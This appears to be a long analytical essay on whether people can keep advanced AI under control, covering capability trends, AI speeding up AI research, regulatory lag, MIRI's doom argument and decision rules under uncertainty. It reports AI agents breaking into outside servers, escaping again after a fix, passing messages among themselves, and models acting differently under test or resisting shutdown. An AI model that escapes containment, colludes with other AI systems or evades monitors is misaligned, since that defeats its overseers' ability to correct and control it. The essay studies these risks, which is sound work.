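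The research group Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability, starting around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training.

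However, a combined index has no natural unit. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) points out that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, but nobody knows whether a ten-point gain on an AI index represents the same gain in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Claims that progress is "exponential" or "slowing" therefore depend partly on how the scale was constructed.

### The sevenfold figure

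*Pretraining loss* measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible continuation of each piece of text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual continuation, so a lower loss means better prediction.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct continuation rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

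This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT‑4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's loss also hardly changed between GPT‑4 and GPT‑5.2, though its models improved enormously in those years. Because the loss missed most of that progress, it could easily exaggerate the progress since.

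The sudden change may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of accumulated research and underused computing power would then have taken effect within a few months. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its code sample is small.

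Loss broke its trend, but the ECI and a similar index of METR's own did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. The sevenfold figure is good evidence that one ingredient of progress at one company has sped up sharply, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

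### AI that builds AI

If AI is speeding up its own development, the acceleration could continue through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI does more of the research that produces the next. If each generation makes research *r* times as fast, but the next generation takes *h* times as much work because researchers have already found the easy improvements, the time between generations is multiplied by *h*/*r* each time. Progress therefore accelerates only if *r* is greater than *h*.

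Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to develop, and each generation speeds up research by a factor of *r* = 1.5. If each generation is *h* = 1.2 times as hard to develop as the last, the second takes 4.8 months, the third takes 3.8, and five generations take about 20 months. If *h* = 1.8, the second takes 7.2 months and five take about 45. AI contributes equally to research in both cases, so evidence that it speeds up research isn't enough to predict runaway progress.

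In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used agents only modestly in January but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. By then, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this three days of "research output", which is too generous because the figure measures running time rather than results.

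People still had to step in on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI also notes that its computing power had grown a lot by the time experiments per researcher reached a record high. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

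Two months later, the agents needed less help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents therefore did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length they could handle alone more than doubled in seven months. Doubling every four months would have multiplied it by 3.4. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents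 ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

METR investigated Anthropic with much greater access than outsiders usually get. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

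Doubling overall progress takes a much larger increase in the speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Suppose half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must arrive three times as fast:

0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so tripling the rate requires the work to go 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine, then raises it to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. People judge their own productivity poorly, but the two estimates roughly agree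 despite coming from very different methods.

The same arithmetic shows how limited computing power could hold research back. If a company's computing power for experiments stayed fixed, a hundredfold increase in research work would bring better methods only ten times as fast. The limit is stricter if some experiments can't be sped up. When a fifth of a project is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast researchers can finish it at most five times as quickly. METR nevertheless saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing power or data, according to Globaia, a website that summarises METR's assessment. METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

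The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, doubts that AI caused the change. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models but agents were still too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have made the same gains from reinforcement learning a year later. METR's reasons for thinking otherwise are among the parts that Anthropic removed, so outsiders cannot check them. The next year should help to decide between the two explanations, because Anthropic's progress should settle at its new pace if the company has only caught up, but could keep accelerating if AI is speeding up its research.

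### What a year's delay costs

If a capability measure doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

Suppose regulators take 12 months to review and respond to evidence of a worrying ability in a new model. If the measure of that ability doubles every four months, the newest system will score eight times as high by the time they act. If it doubles every two months, the score will be 64 times as high. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, and regulators would have to respond within six months to keep the increase to a factor of eight. Even a well-designed rule may arrive after people have stopped using the kind of system it was written for.

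Capability measures do not directly measure danger, though. An eightfold increase in the length of task an agent can complete could leave the risk almost unchanged or raise it a hundredfold. Suppose an agent needs the skill for a 40-hour task to break out of a company's network. An increase from one hour to eight would leave it unable to escape, but an increase from eight hours to 64 would give it enough skill. The danger would then depend on whether it would try to escape and what defences it would meet.

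The evidence behind the *International AI Safety Report*'s reassurance about loss of control was already more than seven months old when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' servers in July.

Companies also have trouble keeping up with their own thresholds. Anthropic has a rule that applies when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI could plausibly be the cause. Shortly before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On Cotra's reading of METR's findings, the company had already crossed it.

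Some responses to AI risks are much faster than passing a law. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this case, oversight worked within days, but only after a failure.

Even a quick response may redirect work more than it slows it. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work it analysed, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed. That may be safe if the other models are weaker, but such restrictions will probably slow the whole field less than the 59% drop suggests.

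### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on AI catastrophe, also made the best-known case that society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products, which is limited by how quickly people and institutions change. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

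In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of prediction software in important decisions about people, such as assessing whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals have good reason to be careful. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. If power companies and hospitals take years to let AI make important decisions, regulators will have years to learn from its early mistakes.

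This is a strong argument about accidents in hospitals, courts and power stations. It applies less well to software companies, which can adopt a new model the day it comes out, and least well to the developers themselves. The typical OpenAI researcher went from modest to heavy use of agents in under eight months. Danger can arise inside a developer's own systems before anyone else adopts the technology, and at least one of the models that broke into outside systems during the summer was an internal research model that Anthropic had not released.

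Those break-ins also show that AI can affect organisations that never chose to use it. Slow adoption limits how much people hand over to AI, but it doesn't protect them from agents that break in. A hospital may spend ten years deciding whether to trust AI with its patients, and an agent can attack its computers in the meantime.

### When the capabilities might arrive

Forecasts of the most important capabilities differ by decades. Cotra's naive extrapolation from the METR findings, which assumes that acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data to estimate that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd's tally of past forecasts found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By contrast, the Forecasting Research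 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives a median date of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters for AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century.

Much of the difference comes from the forecasts using different milestones. An AI system could automate most AI research and be an excellent hacker, and still be worse than a good family lawyer or primary school teacher. The institute also surveyed its panel in April and May, before progress accelerated in the summer. But the early dates extrapolate from about a year of unusually fast progress at one or two companies, and at most one such year can end in superintelligence. Neither 2027 nor 2050 is a reliable deadline for having oversight ready.

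Tests on real work are a reason to doubt the earliest dates. In November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT‑6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met Epoch's standard for its own staff on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index, so models with similar benchmark scores can differ considerably in how useful they are.

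*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of task length with data that OpenAI and Google had released on agents' work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the lengths implied by benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the length for real work doubled every four months, as the benchmark figure recently has, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam's finding that the gap has been widening is more damaging to the forecasts. OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly from June to October than they implied. If that continues, there is considerably more time to develop oversight than the charts suggest.

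### Whether safety work can keep up

Safety research also benefits from better AI. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers learn much more from each month of work. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, but warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

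If AI sped up all research equally, safety researchers would still finish second wherever they were already behind, as in the invented example of the detection method. They could catch up only if AI helped them more than it helped capability researchers, and there is some reason to expect it to help them less. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Capability researchers have plenty of such checks, including the loss and hundreds of benchmarks, but safety researchers often have none. For example, if a test for deception finds nothing, the model may be honest or the test may be poor, and no automatic score can show which is true.

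In a small trial of this kind of work, described in its November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its own researchers judge the results. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks to represent the judgement that AI research in general requires, so weak judgement should slow work on capability too. But someone working to improve a model can try many mediocre ideas and keep whichever raises the score, while a safety team that runs many mediocre tests may only collect reassuring results.

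## Whether the three problems together defeat control

Even if developers can't predict how their systems will fail, competition punishes caution, and capabilities outrun oversight, people won't necessarily lose control of the risks. Neural networks that play chess arguably present all three problems. Their developers can't explain many of the moves, rival teams compete to build the strongest engine, and the engines improved faster than any regulator could have followed. Few people worry about this, because a chess engine can only play chess.

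### The missing premise

An argument is *deductively valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The chess example shows that the argument about control isn't valid as it stands. It lacks the claims that advanced AI will become dangerous enough to need correcting, and that people won't correct it soon enough. A correction here is anything that brings the risk back to an acceptable level, such as a breakthrough in interpretability, a strict law or an agreement to slow down. The repaired argument is short:

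1. Without a strong correction, advanced AI will come to pose an unacceptable risk of irreversible harm.
2. No correction strong enough will arrive in time.
3. So people will not keep the risks of advanced AI under control.

This version is valid, but the three original premises are now only reasons for believing its second line. Someone can accept all three and still think that line is probably false. Poor understanding, competition and speed all make correction harder, but it is an open question how much harder.

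The original conclusion is also qualified by the phrase "unless something changes". If every correction counts as a change, the conclusion means little more than that people will fail unless they do something that works. It is a real prediction only if the present course includes the ordinary reactions of companies, customers and governments. The prediction is then that those reactions will be too weak or too late.

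One way to test the second line is to ask how things could go well. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways for humanity to survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Any one of these is enough. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. If all four are equally likely to fail, each one's chance of failing must be below about 32% for the total to be below 1%.

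The three problems affect all four ways humanity might survive. Rapid progress is evidence against a scientific barrier, competition makes a ban harder, and poor understanding weakens both alignment and detection. Survival is a lower standard than control. Cappelen and colleagues don't count it as an existential disaster if AI systems rule politically but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives.

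### How the problems feed one another

Competition largely determines how fast AI is developed, and faster development leaves less time to understand each system. Because developers understand the systems poorly, they lack the evidence that would justify slowing down, so the competition continues.

Suppose it takes a year to find out whether a model hides its misbehaviour, and companies release a new model every six months. The results will then be about a model two generations old, or four if competition cuts the interval to three months. People who want to carry on can object, with some justification, that the results no longer apply, while those who want to slow down can reply that nobody has shown the new model to be safe. Neither side can settle the dispute, and development continues in the meantime because a company usually needs no proof of safety to start its next training run.

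A loop like this can level off. Suppose rivals speed up by 10%, and the loss of evidence then leads everyone to speed up by another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total approaches 20%. It would keep growing only if each round added at least as much as the one before. The loop can also amplify caution. If companies slowed down a little, researchers would have time to produce better evidence, which might persuade the companies to slow down further. Anthropic delayed a training run even though no incident had prompted it to, which shows that people can push the loop in this direction, even if only slightly.

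The more serious effect is on safeguards. Suppose a developer relies on tests before release, a monitor that watches the system in use, and a team that can shut it down. Each fails in 10% of dangerous cases. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that every failure has the same cause, a lack of time. The testers skipped the slow tests, nobody adjusted the monitor for the new model, and the shutdown team never practised. All three safeguards then fail in the same cases, so they fail together 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. That is the upper limit, since they can't all fail more often than any one of them does.

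Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. If half of each one's failures come from a lack of time that defeats all three, they fail together in about 5% of cases. If only a tenth do, they still fail together in about 1.1% of cases, eleven times the rate for independent failures. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely lower these rates, but more time would make every safeguard more reliable.

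Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each. Three of those conditions closely match the three problems: developers won't accept the added expense or lost performance a technique brings (its *safety tax*), capabilities advance very far or jump suddenly, and a model generalizes from its alignment training in dangerous ways. The third condition could defeat six of the seven techniques.

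Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are the cheapest techniques, but they also share the most weaknesses. Competition therefore pushes developers towards the methods most likely to fail together. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning rather than experiment and call them exploratory. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail for different reasons and so add protection.

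### When there may be no second attempt

The most pessimistic version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which claims that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively.

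Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is impossible. According to Adler's review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they think people could solve it as they solved flight, by trying, crashing and trying again, but that superintelligence may not allow a second try. An AI system is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed, but past a certain point it would succeed, so it must never try. The book calls this transition a gap: "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap." Engineers landing a spacecraft on Mars have a similar problem, because they can only imitate the Martian atmosphere in their tests, but they can build another lander if the first one crashes.

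This version of the argument relies mainly on the problem of poor understanding. The book doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive, and the argument is the same whether a company or a government builds it. Competition matters because it makes it likely that somebody will build superintelligence. Besides the lack of a second try, the argument has three main steps, all disputed.

The first problem is that the system will end up with goals nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who like artificial sweeteners. Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test a model and change it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with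 important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before they let it run a factory.

That process should catch a clumsy system, but it might miss one that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem developers can work on. Engineers have solved many hard problems, but Anthropic's tests didn't reveal how badly aligned some of its models were until after the break-ins.

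The second step is that people would be in the system's way. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so MIRI expects a superintelligence to resist shutdown whatever its goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading presentations of the shutdown problem support the idea that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult, and argues that a clearer view of the problem may weaken the traditional case for existential risk.

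The third step is that the system would win. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who wrote *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* in Understanding AI, expects AI to progress fast enough in the next decade that people should take superhuman systems seriously. Adler reports that Lee also thinks an AI system will probably escape from a laboratory at some point and do significant damage. But Lee doubts that it could cause extinction, partly because he doubts that great intelligence gives anyone that much power. Kraus points out that other people and AI systems would resist, and that even a brilliant scientist needs time for experiments.

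The claim that there is no second try matters most for whether corrections can arrive in time. Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that this claim depends on a sudden jump in capability. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from each system and apply the lessons to the next, slightly stronger one, and most people who work on AI safety expect progress to be gradual enough for this to work. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't need a sudden jump.

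Both have a point, because a system's opportunities can change suddenly even when its abilities don't. A bank clerk who would steal only if sure of getting away with it may behave honestly for years, until the cameras break. MIRI similarly uses the example of a politician, whose conduct in a board game shows nothing about how they would use real power.

But gradual progress also makes a warning more likely. There would be no warning only if every earlier system with a tendency to seize power were patient and skilled enough to hide it. MIRI itself says that the first systems to try deceiving their testers do it badly, but it complains that some observers then conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

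The book includes a story in which an AI system called Sable escapes and starts a pandemic. Kraus finds it implausible because Sable's developers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI system. He is right on the first two points, because leading developers do test their models and the European Union has a law on AI. The lack of suspicion is less far-fetched, because Hugging Face didn't know at first who had broken into its servers.

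### Corrections that might arrive in time

People often fix a dangerous technology after an accident that frightened them but didn't ruin them. If warning incidents are 20 times as likely as disasters, and either could happen at any moment, the chance that a warning comes first is 20/21, or about 95%. In 2026 the warnings did come first. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic searched its old test runs and found break-ins it had missed.

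An incident can serve as a warning only if people hear about it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the European duty to report such incidents has important limits. It cites two more incidents that became known later, one in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the other in June, a breach of an Australian government health portal. An OpenAI agent caused the breach, and Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

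People also have to respond strongly enough to warnings. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. MIRI doubts this would work, because clear evidence of danger doesn't guarantee political will, and switching AI off becomes more expensive as the economy depends more on it. A worse possibility is that the accidents themselves contribute to a disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how many smaller harms could gradually weaken institutions until one more shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

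**AI for defence.** The skills that help an attacker find a security flaw can also help a defender find it first. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that software has for years been better than people at finding such flaws. Although this software was free to everyone, including criminals, it became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Developers have a similar advantage over a misaligned model because they can examine its internals and have other models read everything it writes.

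Using AI to help control AI is difficult because the helpers must be trustworthy. MIRI thinks an AI system clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to rely on. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a period when AI systems are good enough to produce useful ideas and safe enough to use. AI already does much of the work inside the leading companies without having caused a catastrophe, so that period may have begun. But OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another in July, and a monitor that cooperated with the system it watched would be worse than no monitor. Flaws must also be fixed after they are found. An AI system might find a hole in a hospital's software in an hour, but the hospital might take months to install the repair.

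Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can pay experts to look for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI system.

Resilience answers the argument about control better than the other corrections do, because it depends least on solving the three problems. A power company that can run its grid by hand doesn't need to understand the model that attacked its computers. It can prepare before anyone knows which model that will be, and without its competitors' agreement. Resilience also makes a takeover harder, since an escaped system has less power over a society that can manage for a week without computers.

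Resilience has limits, though. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that governments have so far invested too little in resilience. It works best against harm that leaves somebody able to recover, which an AI takeover would not do. Some ways of building resilience could also increase the risk of a takeover. Releasing powerful models openly gives every defender access to them, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still cautiously support open release for now, and change course if AI developed differently from how they expect.

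**Coordination.** An agreement between companies or countries would address competition directly. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban would require people to agree that AI threatens humanity, give up its benefits, and trust everyone else to do the same. Their standard is very high, because the ban would have to protect humanity for thousands of years. A much shorter agreement could still be valuable if it lasted long enough for better tests, laws and defences to catch up. Coordination is the only one of the four corrections that can create more time. The other three all need time, so a lack of it could defeat them together, just as it could defeat a developer's three safeguards.

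The three problems therefore make the missing premise plausible but do not establish it. The premise is more plausible in the case of a sudden takeover by a highly capable system than in the case of a series of smaller disasters, which would leave people alive and able to respond.

### Aeroplanes, reactors and spray cans

People have controlled dangerous technologies before, but some writers doubt that the record applies to AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) questions whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan report that his main reason is that AI's abilities can emerge without its developers expecting them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual early impact doesn't make AI comparable to earlier inventions. The comparisons are still useful if they specify what people understood, what they stood to gain or lose, and how long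 they had.

**Civil aviation** began with poor understanding and strong competition. Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, ahead of its American rivals. In January 1954 one broke up in the air. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up. The two crashes killed 56 people. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until metal fatigue tore it open. Manufacturers around the world used the findings.

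OpenAI made a similar mistake in July, when it repaired the damage from its agents' first breakout without understanding what had happened, and they soon found another way out. Aviation recovered because each crash destroyed one aircraft and left everyone else free to investigate. The industry also had good reason to care, since frightened passengers stay at home, and de Havilland lost its lead to Boeing. AI differs because a single failure, if bad enough, would leave nobody able to investigate it. AI is also harder to test, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a fuselage breaks in the same way in a tank as in the sky.

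**Nuclear power** started with much better theory. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one other on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Adler points out that nobody knows a comparable threshold for AI. But good theory didn't prevent the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Three years earlier, at another plant, Soviet engineers had noticed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of that type of reactor, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous this was. Safety knowledge helps only if it reaches the people who need it, so it is worrying when AI companies keep safety evidence secret.

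Nuclear power companies also had somewhat better incentives to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a reactor accident does most of its harm close to home. They expect accidents in the use of AI to be mostly local too. That seems right for a hospital's diagnostic software, but less so for AI agents that can break into computers in another country. American nuclear companies also learned that one firm's accident could turn the public against them all, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up a joint institute to inspect one another's plants. AI companies have a similar shared interest, but the nuclear companies already had a regulator that could close a plant. Each new reactor also took years to build, while anyone with an AI model's weights can copy them in far less time.

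**Ozone-depleting chemicals** are the most encouraging case for coordination, and they show that governments can act together without certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use the ozone layer as a reason for hope, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals, before scientists had fully settled what was causing the hole.

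The ozone negotiators did have a mechanism that chemists could test in a laboratory, and they had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty. Even the two years between the discovery of the ozone hole and the treaty would be a long time in AI, because a capability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years.

The biggest difference is that companies could sell substitutes. A refrigerator works well with another chemical, so DuPont, the largest producer, could support international limits and stay in business. Nobody has an equally good substitute for powerful AI agents, and MIRI argues that the same machinery makes a superintelligence both useful and dangerous. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a possible substitute called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It was the only technique that Dung and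 Mai judged safe from dangerous generalization, but they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. If researchers could close most of that gap, companies would lose far less by giving up the more dangerous kind.

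## How to decide when the risk is uncertain

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol acted before the science was settled. Experts are similarly unlikely to agree soon on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Developers keep building in the meantime, so waiting for agreement means deciding to let development continue. People can use several well-known rules to decide without agreed probabilities, and those who accept the same facts can reach opposite conclusions if they use different rules.

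### The price of a year

Suppose all the frontier developers could delay their most advanced work by a year. In this invented example, the delay cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a fifth, because safety researchers have more time, and it costs 0.5% as much as the catastrophe would. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the delay, the delay pays on average when

0.2 × *p* > 0.5%

or, in other words, when *p* is above 2.5%.

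If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a delay that did 0.5% as much harm would be as bad as 40 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would do this much harm if it held up a technology able to prevent two thirds of all deaths. Some people hope for a technology like that. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent will put the relative harm of delay much lower. If they put it at 0.05%, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.25%.

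Now suppose experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 30%. The table gives the average loss from each choice as a percentage of the loss from a catastrophe.

| | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.10 | 30.0 |
| Delay for a year | 0.58 | 24.5 |

### Expected value

The expected-value rule is to choose the option with the lowest average loss. Its strength is that it accounts for how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much would be lost by preventing it. Someone who follows the rule over many decisions will usually lose less in total than someone who ignores one of these factors. Under this rule, an optimist who believes the 0.1% estimate would go ahead, while a pessimist who believes the 30% estimate would delay.

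The main objection is that the rule needs a single probability, and these two people disagree on what it is. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 15%, well above the 2.5% at which delay becomes worthwhile. But forecasters often combine estimates that differ this much by taking the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which is only 1.7%. Whether they should delay therefore depends on which average they use.

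It may be easier to ask how likely the pessimist is to be right. Assuming one of the two is right, delay is the better choice if that probability is above 8%. The threshold is this low because ignoring a correct pessimist leads to a loss of 5.5, while listening to a mistaken one leads to a loss of only 0.48.

### Precaution

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Someone who follows expected value could accept this modest principle. Stronger versions require preparing for the worst, such as by acting as if the highest credible estimate were true. In the example, that estimate is 30%, so under this rule developers should delay. The best argument for the rule is that people can resume work after an unnecessary delay but can't undo an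 irreversible harm whose risk they underestimated.

A stricter version ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. Oddly, it favours going ahead over delaying, because the worst outcome of going ahead is a catastrophe, a loss of 100, while the worst outcome of delaying is the same catastrophe plus the loss from the delay, a total of 100.5. Only a measure that ruled out the catastrophe completely would do better than going ahead, so people who reason this way see no benefit in a delay and tend to favour a complete stop.

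Leiss and Smith take roughly this view when they say that no benefit could justify even the remotest chance of extinction through AI. But stopping also carries a remote chance of extinction, since a pandemic might kill everyone when a better AI system would have found a vaccine in time. However unlikely this is, it means that no available choice could meet a standard of zero risk. Their argument is stronger if they mean that the risk from AI is far greater than the risks governments accept from other technologies.

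### Limits on acceptable risk

Regulators often set a limit on a risk before anyone compares costs and benefits. The strongest reason is fairness. A company that profits from a dangerous activity shouldn't be free to trade strangers' lives against its revenue, even if the total benefits outweigh the harms.

American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. The limit for airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about a 1 in 114,000 chance over a year of continuous flying. British safety regulators instead consider an individual's yearly risk of death. For a member of the public, they generally treat a risk above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion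 to the benefit.

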